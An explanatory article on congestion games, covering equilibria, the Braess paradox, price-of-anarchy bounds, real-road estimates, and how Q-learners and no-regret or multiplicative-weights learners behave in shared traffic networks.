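# Individual and social optimality among learners in congestion games

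## What is a congestion game, and what does it mean to learn in one?

A congestion game is a mathematical model of many agents who choose among shared resources, each of which gets slower as more agents use it. The standard example is road traffic, where drivers pick routes that share roads, and the travel time on each road depends on how many drivers are on it. Researchers apply the same model to data packets on the internet and electricity on power grids.

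Traffic engineers were using the idea of a congestion game by 1952, and game theorists generalized it in 1973. More recent work replaces the well-informed driver of the older theory with a learning algorithm that picks a route, records how long the trip took, and adjusts its next choice. Whether the resulting traffic is good depends on whose delays we count and how we combine them.

### Players, routes and latencies

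A congestion game has a set of players and a set of resources. In a road network, the resources are links (stretches of road), and a player's possible actions are the routes from its origin to its destination. Each route is a set of links. Every link e has a latency function ℓₑ(k), which gives the delay on that link when k players use it. The delay depends only on how many players use the link, not on which ones. A player's latency is the sum of the delays along its route. *Taming the Exponential Action Set* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets up the same game with rewards in place of delays, so players maximise reward instead of minimising latency.

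Latency functions can take many shapes, provided that more traffic never makes a link faster. Some links have so much capacity that their delay is constant, while on others delay rises linearly with traffic. Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, assumed that speed falls linearly with traffic and derived a journey time of b / (1 − q/p) for a route, where q is the flow added to the route, b is the journey time when q is zero, and p is a constant of the road. The journey time grows without limit as q approaches p.

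The basic model also assumes fixed demand, meaning that a given number of travellers all drive, however full the roads are. This assumption is convenient but fairly strong, since real drivers sometimes take the train or stay at home to avoid congestion.

### Equilibrium, with few players and with many

A player's best response is the route with the lowest latency for that player, given the others' choices. If every player is on a best response, no one can gain by switching alone, and the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is "pure" when each player takes one route rather than randomising. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that every congestion game has at least one pure equilibrium, which is not true of games in general.

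The reason is worth a short detour. For any arrangement of the players, go through the links one by one and add up the delays that the link would show with one user, with two users, and so on up to its actual number of users kₑ:

Φ = Σₑ [ℓₑ(1) + ℓₑ(2) + … + ℓₑ(kₑ)]

When one player changes route, Φ gains a term for each link the player joins, equal to the player's new delay there, and loses the last term for each link the player leaves, equal to the player's old delay there. So Φ changes by exactly as much as the player's own latency. If players keep making improving switches, one at a time, Φ falls at every step. There are only finitely many arrangements, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium. In 1996, Monderer and Shapley named games with such a function potential games. Φ is not the players' total delay, which is one reason an equilibrium need not be good for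 the group.

Rosenthal's result shows that a pure equilibrium exists, but a game may have several. For example, when two drivers choose between two identical roads, there are two pure equilibria, one for each way of assigning the drivers to different roads. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) and *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) both state that congestion games have a unique pure equilibrium. This is close to true only when there are so many players, each so small, that no single player affects any delay.

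This limiting case is the one traffic engineers usually have in mind. Wardrop took a fixed flow of traffic Q, free to divide itself among several routes between the same two places, and proposed two criteria for how it might divide. Under his first criterion the journey times on all the routes in use are equal, and no unused route would be quicker for a single vehicle. He thought this "quite a likely one in practice", because traffic should settle where no driver can save time by choosing a new route. It is the Nash equilibrium of a game with very many small players, and the literature calls it the Wardrop equilibrium or the user equilibrium. The two names mean the same thing. (The steering paper by Carissimo and colleagues attaches "User Equilibrium" to the selfish outcome and "Wardrop Equilibrium" to the one that a central planner would arrange, which departs from standard usage.)

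Wardrop's second criterion is that the average journey time be as low as possible. When demand is fixed, this also minimises the total time vehicles spend on the road. An assignment of players to routes that meets this criterion is the average-latency optimum, which most authors call the social optimum or the system optimum. In Wardrop's one numerical example, with three hypothetical routes, the average journey time was only slightly lower at the optimum than at equilibrium. The gap can be much wider on other networks.

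### The Braess network

Research in this field often uses one small network as an example. The mathematician Dietrich Braess published it in German in 1968, and *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005) is the English translation. The network has four nodes: a start, an end and two points in between. In the original, every link slows down with traffic, at different rates. Later papers mostly use a simpler version with two links that slow down with traffic, two links with constant delay and a connecting link with no delay.

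In the simpler version, the upper road starts with a congestible link, followed by a link with a constant delay of 1. The lower road has the same two kinds of link in the opposite order. The connecting link runs from the middle of the upper road to the middle of the lower road. Let x be the share of all players on the upper congestible link and y the share on the lower one. The delay on each congestible link equals its share of players, and the three possible routes have the following delays.

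| Route | Links, in order | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| up | upper congestible link, constant link | x + 1 |
| down | constant link, lower congestible link | 1 + y |
| cross | upper congestible link, connecting link, lower congestible link | x + y |

Players who cross use both congestible links and so count towards both x and y. The fraction of players who cross is the crossing share, c.

Two arrangements serve as reference points. If everyone crosses, x and y are both 1 and every player has a latency of 2. This is an equilibrium because a player who switches to up or down still has a latency of 2, with 1 from the full congestible link and 1 from the constant link. If half the players go up, half go down and nobody crosses, x and y are both one half and every player has a latency of 1.5.

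No arrangement has a lower average than 1.5. The players on the upper congestible link are a share x of the total and each spends x there, while the remaining share 1 − x goes down and spends 1 on the lower road's constant link. The same count holds for y. Adding up,

average latency = x² + (1 − x) + y² + (1 − y) = 2 − x(1 − x) − y(1 − y).

The product x(1 − x) is at most 1/4, and it equals 1/4 only when x = 1/2, so the even split minimizes average latency.

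With very many small players, universal crossing is also the only equilibrium. With finitely many, there are others. For example, if one of 100 players goes up, one goes down and 98 cross, the first two have a latency of 1.99 and the rest 1.98, and nobody can lower their latency by switching. These extra equilibria are so close to universal crossing that they make little practical difference, and they converge to it as the number of players grows.

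### One learner, step by step

Players at an equilibrium have no reason to change their choices, but the definition doesn't specify how they would get there. Drivers usually don't know the latency functions or where everyone else is going, but they have experience from repeated trips. In the learning version of the game, the same players therefore face the same network in every round and can use their experience of earlier rounds when they choose.

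The learner that matters most in what follows is the Q-learner, named after the Q under which the theory of reinforcement learning files the estimated value of an action. (Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and reward.) On the Braess network its whole memory is a table of three numbers, Q(up), Q(down) and Q(cross). Each is a running estimate of the reward from that route, and the reward r is the negative of the latency, so −1.5 is better than −2. A round goes like this:

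1. With probability 1 − ε the learner takes the route with the highest estimate. With probability ε it explores, which means that it draws one of the three routes at random, each with equal chance.
2. All players travel at once, and their choices together fix the latencies.
3. The learner receives the reward r for the route a that it took, and revises that one estimate: Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)).

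The term in brackets is the surprise, the difference between the reward the learner received and the estimate in its table. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the surprise is added to the estimate. If α = 1, the new estimate is simply the reward from the last trip on that route, and if α = 0, the estimate never changes. For values in between, each estimate is a weighted average of past rewards in which older trips count for less. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax interpret 1/α as roughly the number of observations a learner needs before its estimate catches up with a change. With α = 0.1, ten trips close about 65 per cent of the gap between the old estimate and the new reward.

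Suppose a learner with α = 0.1 has the estimates −1.8 for up, −1.7 for down and −1.6 for cross. It crosses, but so does everyone else, and the reward is −2. The surprise is −0.4, and the learner adds a tenth of it to its estimate, so Q(cross) drops to −1.64. That is still the highest estimate, so the learner crosses again. If the road stays as bad, the estimate falls to −1.676 and then to about −1.708, and down becomes the learner's usual choice. The estimate of −1.7 for down may be long out of date by then, because the learner hasn't updated it while crossing. Exploration helps by occasionally making the learner take a route that looks worse, which updates the estimate for that route.

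When many learners share a network, their exploration makes latencies fluctuate even while nobody's preferences change. With 100 learners and ε = 0.1, about ten explore in a given round, and six or seven of those take a route other than the one they prefer.

This is the simplest form of the algorithm. The general form keeps a separate row of estimates for each situation, or "state", that the agent can observe, and adds a discounted estimate of future rewards to each reward. In the paper on cycles, Carissimo and colleagues study a variant with more information, in which learners also update their estimates for routes they did not take, at a separate, slower rate.

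A theorem guarantees that a single Q-learner in an environment with fixed rules will find the best behaviour if it tries everything often enough. No such guarantee covers a congestion game with many learners, because each learner's environment consists largely of other learners, which are also changing.

Much of the theory concerns a broader type of agent, the no-regret learner, whose long-run average cost is no higher than that of the best single action in hindsight, given what the other players did in each round. Carissimo and colleagues, in the steering paper, describe it as an agent that eventually plays the optimal actions. That is a stronger condition, because a learner can have no regret on average and still keep changing routes forever.

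Lastly, a steering designer is a party that influences learners through tolls, rewards or recommendations without choosing for them.

### By what standard?

A steering designer needs a target, but a congestion game has no single right answer, because what is best for one learner may not be best for the population. In the steering paper, Carissimo and colleagues use the phrase "pluralistic notions of optimality" to distinguish their problem from machine teaching, which means selecting training data so that a learner arrives at a known right answer.

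The phrase dates from 2025, but the difficulty already appears in Braess's 1968 paper. Braess judged a traffic flow by the travel time of its slowest driver. He named the mean travel time as an alternative and held that mathematics could not decide between the two. In the translation by Braess and colleagues, the decision "must be left to the traffic planners". He required only that an optimal flow leave no way to make every driver faster at once. In a footnote, he explained his own choice by asking whether anyone can be required to put up with a long drive to lower the mean.

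We can judge an outcome by four standards. It meets the first, individual best response, if each player has the quickest route available, given what the others do. Average latency is the total delay divided by the number of players, so a minute counts the same whoever loses it. The latency of the worst off is the delay on the slowest trip, which is the measure Braess used. Total welfare is the value that players get from their trips minus all real costs, with tolls and other payments counted as transfers.

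Much of the learning literature uses "welfare" in a narrower sense than total welfare. Dong and colleagues define social welfare as the sum of the players' rewards. In the steering experiments, welfare is average latency, rescaled so that a latency of 2 becomes 0 and a latency of 1.5 becomes 1. This narrower sense is sufficient when demand is fixed and players are identical. When people can choose not to travel, or value their time differently, average latency no longer measures total welfare.

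## Why can the best choice for each learner be worse for all?

A player who joins a road slows down everyone else on it, but the player's own travel time doesn't include this extra delay. So every player can end up slower than under some other arrangement, even though each has picked the quickest route available.

### The cost that a player leaves out

Suppose a flow x of very small players uses a link with latency ℓ(x). Together they spend x · ℓ(x) on the link. If the flow grows slightly, that total grows at the rate

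d/dx [x · ℓ(x)] = ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x),

where ℓ′(x) is the rate at which the delay rises with traffic. The newcomer bears ℓ(x) and chooses by it. The other players bear x · ℓ′(x), which is the externality of the newcomer's choice. A Q-learner is in the same position as a human driver here, since the only reward that enters its table is its own latency.

*The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Jeong and Gastner, 2007) gives an example with two roads between the same places. One is a narrow bridge whose delay equals the number of drivers on it, and the other is a wide freeway whose delay is always 10. With ten drivers, all of them take the bridge at equilibrium, each with a delay of 10, for a total of 100. If five took each road, the delay would be 5 on the bridge and 10 on the freeway, for a total of 75. Nobody would be slower, and half the drivers would be twice as fast. But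 a freeway driver who moved back to the bridge would cut their own delay from 10 to 6 while adding 1 to the delay of each of the five drivers already there, raising the total to 76.

A marginal-cost toll of x · ℓ′(x) on each link charges players for the delay they cause. With five drivers on the bridge, each faces 5 in delay plus 5 in toll, the same total as on the freeway, so nobody gains by switching. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, state the general rule that the average-latency optimum is an equilibrium of the game in which players face ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x) on every link instead of ℓ(x). They trace this rule to work by Beckmann and colleagues in the 1950s. It requires x · ℓ(x) to be convex, which means that each further bit of traffic adds at least as much to total delay as the bit before. It also assumes that players mind a unit of toll as much as a unit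 of delay. The toll leads drivers to choose the optimal routes, but whether they end up better off depends on how the toll money is used.

### The Braess network, one switch at a time

On the Braess network, let a share c of the players cross and let the rest split evenly between up and down. Each congestible link then carries c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2 of the players, which gives

- crossing: 1 + c
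- up or down: (3 + c)/2
- average: c(1 + c) + (1 − c)(3 + c)/2 = (3 + c²)/2.

When a fraction c of the players cross, crossing is faster than the other routes by (1 − c)/2, which is positive until everybody crosses. Players who respond to their own latencies therefore push c towards 1, and the average latency rises from 1.5 to 2. The average rises only slightly at first. When a fifth of the players cross, they take 1.2, the others take 1.6, and the average is 1.52. Once more than half cross, even the crossers take longer than the 1.5 everyone took at the even split, but crossing is still each player's quickest route.

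With 100 players, 50 going up and 50 going down, total latency is 150. Now one player switches from up to cross. This player still uses the upper congestible link, but replaces the constant link, which takes 1, with the lower congestible link, which now has 51 users and takes 0.51. The switch saves the player 0.49 but adds 0.01 to the delay of each of the 50 players already on the lower link, or 0.50 in all, so total latency rises by 0.01 to 150.01.

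Later switches to a congestible link harm the other players much more and help the switching player much less than earlier ones. When 98 players already use the link, the next one to join gains 0.01, while the others lose a total of 0.98. Each switch is still a best response for the player who makes it.

The marginal-cost toll would stop this at the start. When players split evenly, the toll is 0.5 on each congestible link. A player going up would face 1.5 in delay and 0.5 in toll, and a player who crossed would face 1 of each. Both total 2, so crossing would no longer offer an advantage.

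### What equilibrium minimises instead

Selfish switching minimises Rosenthal's potential Φ rather than total latency. In the game with 100 players, Φ falls from 125.5 at the even split to 101 when everyone crosses, while total latency rises from 150 to 200.

The two differ because Φ sums the delays on a link as if the players arrived in order and each kept the delay it met on arrival. Total latency charges every user the final delay, including the part that later arrivals caused. With very many small players the sum becomes an integral:

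Φ = Σₑ ∫₀^xₑ ℓₑ(t) dt, while total latency = Σₑ xₑ · ℓₑ(xₑ).

A link with linear latency ax + b contributes ½ax² + bx to the potential Φ and ax² + bx to total latency. Selfish players therefore behave like a planner who counts fixed travel times in full but only half of the congestion delay.

The conflict therefore requires a mixture of constant delay and delay that grows with traffic. If every delay is constant, Φ equals total latency. If every delay is proportional to traffic, Φ is exactly half of total latency, so the same flow minimises both. Roughgarden and Tardos point out that equilibrium is then optimal on any network. In the Braess network and the bridge example, players choose between a road that congests and one that doesn't. Φ counts only half of the congestion delay, so at equilibrium too many players take the road that congests.

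### How large the loss can be

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the ratio now known as the price of anarchy in 1999, using the cost of the worst-off player as the social cost. Roughgarden and Tardos used total latency, and most later work has followed them. With fixed demand, total and average latency give the same ratio. The social cost usually excludes tolls. In *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019), Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden let taxes change players' choices but still measure the system by delay alone. The ratio also applies only if players reach equilibrium. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues found in *The route to chaos in routing games* that learners that never settle can do much worse.

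For linear latencies and very many small players, the potential Φ gives a rough limit on total latency at equilibrium. Φ is always between half the total latency and all of it. Equilibrium minimizes Φ, so its total latency is at most twice the optimum.

Roughgarden and Tardos lower this limit from 2 to 4/3. In the Braess network, counting all the players together as one unit of traffic, everyone crosses at equilibrium and total latency is 2. If only half the traffic travels, along the same routes, each congestible link takes 1/2, each trip takes 1, and total latency is 1/2. For linear latencies, halving an equilibrium always gives the optimum for half the traffic, because the marginal cost at half the flow, 2a(x/2) + b, equals the latency ax + b that players compared at equilibrium. Adding back the other half of the traffic, by whatever routes, therefore adds at least 2 per unit, or 1 in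 all, so the total latency for the full traffic is at least 1.5. On a general network, the first half contributes at least a quarter of the equilibrium total and the second at least half of it, so the optimum is at least three quarters of the equilibrium total. The Braess network and the bridge example both reach this limit.

This limit does not hold for steeper latencies. Suppose one of two roads has a constant latency of 1 and the other has a latency of x^p, where x is the share of players on it. At equilibrium everybody takes the second road and has a latency of 1, whatever p is. With p = 10, a planner who moved about 21 per cent of the players to the constant road would cut the latency for the remaining 79 per cent from 1 to 1/11. Average latency would fall to about 0.28, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. In *Routing Games in the Wild*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras mention a fourth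 power as a proposed model of road traffic. With p = 4, the ratio is 2.15. The ratio grows without limit as p grows.

Even for arbitrary latencies, Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the total latency at equilibrium is no more than the total latency of an optimum that carries twice as much traffic. They change the latency functions so that no link is ever faster than it is at equilibrium. Every route then takes at least as long as the equilibrium routes, so the total latency for twice the traffic is at least twice the equilibrium total. The change adds at most one equilibrium total to the total latency of any flow, so under the original functions, twice the traffic still has a total latency at least as high as the equilibrium total. On the Braess network, the best arrangement for twice as many players sends half up and half down, with a latency of 2 each, the same latency that each of the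 original players has at equilibrium.

In the steering paper, Carissimo and colleagues report this theorem as an upper bound of 2 on the price of anarchy for any increasing cost functions. That is a mistake, because the 2 in the theorem multiplies the traffic, not the delay. The road with tenth-power delay has a price of anarchy well above 2. The mistake also weakens their case by making the possible gain from steering look smaller than it is.

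Spare capacity restores a limit. In lecture slides, Roughgarden (2009) gives a bound of ½(1 + 1/√β) for a network in which a fraction β of every link stays unused, and concludes that 10 per cent is enough for near-optimal routing. That conclusion seems generous, because the formula still allows a ratio of about 2.1 at 10 per cent.

### Fewer players, worse equilibria

The limit of 4/3 assumes that each player is too small to affect any delay. For a finite number of equally large players and linear latencies, Koutsoupias and Christodoulou, in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, and Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005), in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, independently proved that the limit on the average-latency ratio is 5/2. Awerbuch and colleagues also showed that the limit rises to about 2.618 when players differ in size.

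Koutsoupias and Christodoulou reach a ratio of 5/2 with as few as three players. There are six resources, h₁, h₂, h₃ and g₁, g₂, g₃, and the delay on each equals its number of users. Player 1 can take either h₁ and g₁, or g₂, h₂ and h₃. The other two players have the same options with the indices shifted cyclically. If everyone takes the short option, each player has two resources to itself and a latency of 2. If everyone takes the long option, each h has two users, each g has one, and every player has a latency of 5. A player who switched back to the short option would be the third user of one resource and the second user of the other, for a latency of 3 + 2 = 5, so no player gains by switching. A very small player would add nothing to either delay, so it would expect a latency of 2 + 1 = 3 and would switch. Large players can get stuck in worse equilibria because they add to the delay on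 any resource they switch to.

The price of anarchy is based on the worst equilibrium of a game, but steering players to the best one doesn't always achieve the optimum. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, found that with linear latencies, the average latency of even the best equilibrium can be about 1.577 times the optimum, though never more than 1.6 times. The theorem about twice the traffic also fails, and Awerbuch and colleagues note that no fixed multiple of the traffic would make it hold.

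### The same equilibrium under another social cost

All the ratios since 4/3 refer to total or average latency. If the social cost is instead the latency of the worst-off player, the assessment of the same equilibrium can change completely. Koutsoupias and Christodoulou construct an example, shown here with 91 players. One player travels along ten consecutive stretches of road, and each stretch also has nine local travellers. Each stretch has one short road, whose delay equals its number of users, and nine long roads, whose delay is ten times their number of users. At equilibrium everybody takes the short roads, so each has ten users and takes 10. A lone driver on a long road would also take 10, so no one gains by switching. The through traveller's whole trip takes 100. If the locals on each stretch used separate long roads, their trips would still take 10, and the through traveller's would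 take only 10.

The total in this network is 1,000 at equilibrium. The lowest possible total is 750, reached when five players take the short road in each stretch. The table compares this network with the earlier examples.

| Network | Average latency, equilibrium ÷ lowest possible | Slowest trip, equilibrium ÷ lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge and freeway | 1.33 | 1 |
| Constant road and tenth-power road | 3.5 | 1 |
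| Braess network, very small players | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Ten stretches, 91 players | 1.33 | 10 |

For a designer who cares only about the slowest trip, the two-road networks need no fix, but the ten stretches have a severe problem. Measured by the average trip, the loss on the ten stretches is moderate, the same as on the Braess network.

The general limits also differ. With linear latencies, Koutsoupias and Christodoulou show that the worst-off ratio can grow with the square root of the number of players when players have different origins and destinations, but is at most 5/2 when all players have the same options. Network shape also affects the limit, and *The Price of Anarchy for Selfish Ring Routing is Two* (2012) gives a limit of 2 for the worst-off ratio on ring-shaped networks with linear latencies.

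### Estimates for real roads

Mathematicians design networks to produce the worst cases, but Youn and colleagues modelled a real one, the principal roads of Boston and Cambridge, with 88 intersections and 246 one-way links. Delay on each link was a fixed travel time plus a term, fitted to data, that rose with the tenth power of traffic. They sent all the traffic from Harvard Square to Boston Common and computed the equilibrium and the optimum for different volumes. Total travel time at equilibrium was at most 1.30 times the optimum, a peak reached at 10,000 vehicles an hour. The highest ratio was 1.24 for one trip in London and 1.28 for one in New York.

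The Boston figure means that drivers spend 30 per cent more time travelling than they would at the optimum. About 23 per cent of their actual travel time is therefore wasted, not 30 per cent as Youn and colleagues describe it. These are peak values from a model in which every driver makes the same trip, and the ratio was lower at most traffic volumes. Still, the Braess effect appeared in all three cities. In the Boston model, closing any one of six streets would have made equilibrium traffic faster. The same was true of seven streets in London and twelve in New York.

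The potential helps explain why the ratio peaks at intermediate volumes. In light traffic, fixed travel times dominate, and Φ nearly equals total latency. In very heavy traffic, congestion dominates, and with linear latencies Φ is close to half of total latency. In both cases, nearly the same flow minimises Φ and total latency. This is only a tendency. In *When is selfish routing bad?*, Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2020) constructed a three-link network on which the ratio stays clearly above 1 at every volume of traffic.

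The best evidence from observed trips comes from Singapore, where Monnot and colleagues used data from 15,875 students carrying sensors that logged their location every 13 seconds. They divided the students' actual travel times to school by the times the best routes would have taken on an empty network, and got 1.34. If the traffic was at equilibrium, this ratio is an upper bound on the price of anarchy, because no planner can make full roads faster than empty ones. An earlier figure for Singapore, which *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) also treats as an upper bound, was between 1.11 and 1.22.

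The equilibrium condition holds only roughly. Among students who kept to the same means of transport, about 94 per cent took the same route every day, which suggests they had settled. But when students are grouped by neighbourhood, school, means of transport and approximate time of travel, those who weren't the fastest in their group took on average about six minutes longer than the fastest, on a typical trip of 29 minutes. Some had apparently settled on routes that weren't their best response.

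Monnot and colleagues also warn against reading a low price of anarchy as a sign of good traffic. With 1,000 drivers in the bridge example, 10 take the bridge at equilibrium and 5 at the optimum. The price of anarchy is only 1.0025, but nearly everyone takes the slow road in both cases. A value near 1 means that rerouting the same drivers would save little time, even if their trips are long.

Estimates of this kind may also be too low because the basic model assumes that a crowded link delays only the players who use it. A real queue can grow back past a junction and delay drivers headed elsewhere. Thunig and Nagel (2016), in *Braess's paradox in an agent-based transport model*, simulated 3,600 drivers on a Braess network, with one departing every second. When the links were long enough to hold the queues, total travel time at equilibrium was 1.6 times the optimum. All the drivers took the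 middle route at first, then spread to the outer routes once the queue had made the middle route slow.

With shorter links, the queue spilled back past the fork where the routes divide. Drivers were then delayed before they could choose a route, and crossing by the connecting link was still the quickest option once they reached the fork. All 3,600 drivers crossed, and the ratio reached 3.0. It would have kept rising if departures had continued for longer. Removing the connecting link brought the ratio back to about 1.0, and a traffic signal that opened the link for one second in every minute brought it to 1.1.

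## What is optimal for a single learner, and where do many learners end up?

If every learner on the Braess network took its quickest route, they would all cross and have a latency of 2. Simulated Q-learners can average a lower latency because many of them don't take their quickest route. Whether those learners are failing depends on what a learner should try to achieve over many rounds.

### Several meanings of "individually optimal"

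For a single trip, the best response to the other players' current choices is a good standard of optimality. But over many trips the other players are learning too, so a player's choice on one trip can change what the others choose later.

*If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) illustrates this with a two-player game. The row player picks top or bottom, and the column player picks left or right. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's, and higher is better.

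| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| top | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| bottom | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Bottom gives the row player one more than top in either column, so it is always the best response. But if the row player keeps playing bottom, an attentive column player will learn to play left, and the row player gets 2 a round. The row player can get 3 a round by always playing top, because the column player will then learn to play right. Shoham and colleagues conclude that in a setting with several learners, "one cannot separate learning from teaching".

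The no-regret standard has the same limitation, because it assumes that the others would have made the same choices whatever the player did. A row player who always plays top against right has a regret of 1 a round, since bottom would have earned 4 instead of 3. Yet switching to bottom permanently would lower the payoff to 2 once the column player responded. Shoham and colleagues raise this objection using the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if neither defects. A player with no regret there always defects, which rules out the cooperation that two players could maintain by copying each other's last move.

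A broader standard is the best policy for the repeated game, where a policy can depend on everything the player has seen so far. Folk theorems show that repetition can sustain outcomes that selfish players would abandon in a single round. Scarsini and Tomala (2012), in *Repeated congestion games with bounded rationality*, prove a partial folk theorem for congestion games. Selfish players can sustain a Pareto-optimal outcome, where no player could do better without another doing worse, even if they observe only the delays on the resources they use. Under some conditions on the number of players and the structure of the game, very simple strategies are enough.

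A rule for the Braess network with 100 players illustrates the principle, although it is not Scarsini and Tomala's construction. On a normal day, 50 players go up and 50 go down. If either congestible link has any other number of users on a normal day, everyone crosses the next day and then goes back to normal. A player who crosses on a normal day cuts their latency from 1.5 to 1.01, a gain of 0.49, but has a latency of 2 instead of 1.5 the next day, a loss of 0.5. A player who cares about tomorrow's trip almost as much as today's is therefore better off not crossing. The threat is credible because nobody gains by leaving the crossing route while everyone else is on it.

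This rule is fragile in several ways:

- Players need to know the traffic on both links. When someone switches from up to cross, only the lower link gets busier, so the players going up notice nothing on their own trips.
- Nobody can explore. If each player explored with probability 0.01, at least one of the 100 would stray on nearly half of all normal days, and each time everyone would have to cross the next day.
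- The game can't have a known last day. Nobody could punish a player who crossed on that day, so everyone would cross. The threat for the day before would then be empty as well, and so on back to the start. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing* (2025), a study of language-model agents, uses a Braess game with a fixed number of rounds, and in the only equilibrium with credible threats all players cross in every round.

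Even without these problems, a folk theorem shows only that a good outcome can be stable. Crossing every day is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the theorem gives no reason to expect learners to find the better one.

The last standard applies to the learning rule itself. A rule is optimal in this sense if no other rule would serve its owner better, given the rules the other players use. Shoham and colleagues list this as one of five purposes of research on multi-agent learning, and they knew of only one paper that had pursued it. The other purposes are to compute equilibria, to describe how people and other natural agents learn, to coordinate a team with a common payoff, and to design an agent that earns a high reward among others of a given kind. They argue that showing that a learning rule converges to equilibrium is not a worthwhile goal by itself. A company that owned every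 vehicle on a road network would face the team problem and could forbid its vehicles to cross. The owner of a single vehicle has a different problem, but both owners would care about convergence only as a way to shorten trips.

### What the absence of regret guarantees

Despite its limits as a goal for individuals, the no-regret standard helps predict how well a group will do, because it bounds the group's total latency even if the players' strategies never converge. The bound comes from what Roughgarden called a smoothness argument. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) sets out this argument for utilities, and it works the same way for delays.

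Smoothness compares any arrangement of the players, with total latency C, to an optimal arrangement, with total latency C*. Each player's hypothetical latency is what they would have if they switched to their part in the optimal arrangement while everyone else stayed put. The game is smooth if, for some fixed numbers λ and μ with μ below 1, these hypothetical latencies always sum to at most λC* + μC.

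Congestion games with linear latencies have this property. Suppose k players use a link now and m players would use it at the optimum. Each of those m, switching alone, would find at most k + 1 users there, counting themselves. On a link whose delay equals its number of users, they would therefore add at most m(k + 1) to the hypothetical sum. For whole numbers,

m(k + 1) ≤ (5/3)m² + (1/3)k²,

where m² and k² are the link's contributions to C* and C. Adding up the links gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The same numbers work for any linear latency.

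Now let the players learn over many rounds. A player with no regret does at least as well on average as by always taking their own route in the optimum. If R is the players' total regret per round, then

average C ≤ (5/3)C* + (1/3)(average C) + R,

and therefore average C ≤ (5/2)C* + (3/2)R. As regret disappears, the limit becomes 5/2, the same as for equilibria. The argument never assumes that anyone stops changing routes. Blum and colleagues had already studied groups of no-regret learners in 2008. For very many small players, as Chotibut and colleagues recount, the worst ratio such learners can reach in the long run is the ordinary price of anarchy.

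On the Braess network with very many small players, we can say exactly where no-regret learners end up. Let u be the share who go up and d the share who go down. Everyone except the players going up uses the lower congestible link, so its delay is 1 − u. A player going up could have avoided the constant delay of 1 by crossing, and would have saved u. Likewise, a player going down would have saved d. So

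- average regret = u² + d²
- average latency = 2 − (u + d) + (u² + d²).

If regret goes to zero, u and d must be close to zero in nearly every round, and the average latency goes to 2. No-regret learners on this network therefore end up with the worst outcome the limit of 4/3 allows. Learners can average less than 2 only if some of them have regret for not crossing.

However, players who accept nearly optimal trips can be much better off as a group than players who insist on the best. If half the players cross and the rest split evenly, the average regret is 0.125 and the average latency is 1.625. Two learning algorithms with similar regret can therefore produce quite different traffic.

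Some algorithms do reach equilibrium. In *D3C* (2020), simulated drivers learned by gradient descent, adjusting their choices in small steps to reduce their own delay. They settled at the equilibrium of a Braess network, where their delay was 80/65, or about 1.23, times the optimum.

### When learning never settles

The smoothness argument applies to learners only once their regret is small. Chotibut and colleagues studied multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm whose regret can stay large if its learning rate is fixed. Each learner keeps a weight for each route. After every round, it multiplies each weight by (1 − η) raised to the power of that route's delay, where η is the learning rate. It then picks a route with probability proportional to its weight. Unlike a basic Q-learner, it needs the delay on every route, including those it did not take.

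They first looked at two roads, each with a delay proportional to its traffic. On such roads the equilibrium is already optimal, so there should be nothing to fix. When the roads are identical, the share x on one of them changes from round to round by

x → x / (x + (1 − x) · exp(a(x − ½))),

where a is close to η times the total traffic N. If a is at most 8, traffic settles at an even split. If a is larger, almost any starting point leads to a cycle in which most drivers switch back and forth between the two roads.

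For example, suppose 2,000 drivers choose between two roads, the delay on each road is half its number of users, and the learning rate is 0.01, so that a is about 20. If 60 per cent start on the first road, all the drivers see that it is slower and shift weight to the other, but together they shift far too much. The share on the first road falls to 17 per cent in the next round, then goes to 99, 1 and 99 per cent. From then on, more than 99 per cent of the drivers are on one road in every round. Their average delay is about 986, although an even split would give everyone a delay of 500.

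Averaged over time, each road still carries half the traffic, as at equilibrium. Chotibut and colleagues proved that this always happens with two such roads. But these averages don't reflect the delays drivers face, because when a road is full, most drivers are on it. A driver who always took the same road, regardless of experience, would have an average delay of 500, about half that of the learners.

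If the two roads differ, the learners settle with light traffic, but as traffic grows they alternate between two states, then four, and eventually become chaotic, with no regular pattern. Two populations that start almost alike can then drift apart and come close again indefinitely. Chotibut and colleagues extended these results to more routes, steeper latencies, mixed populations, and finite but large numbers of players.

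None of this contradicts the smoothness argument, because the learners have large regret. If the learning rate shrinks over time, regret eventually goes to zero, but Chotibut and colleagues point out that the chaotic period before then can be arbitrarily long. If the number of players also grows slowly, the chaotic period may never end. The guarantee is therefore correct but can be useless over any period a traffic planner cares about.

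How much this matters for real traffic is less clear. The instability depends on the learning rate multiplied by the traffic, so learners that halved their rate whenever traffic doubled would stay about as stable as before. In the model, the whole population also reacts at once to yesterday's delays, while real commuters may react more slowly, as the fixed habits of the Singapore students suggest.

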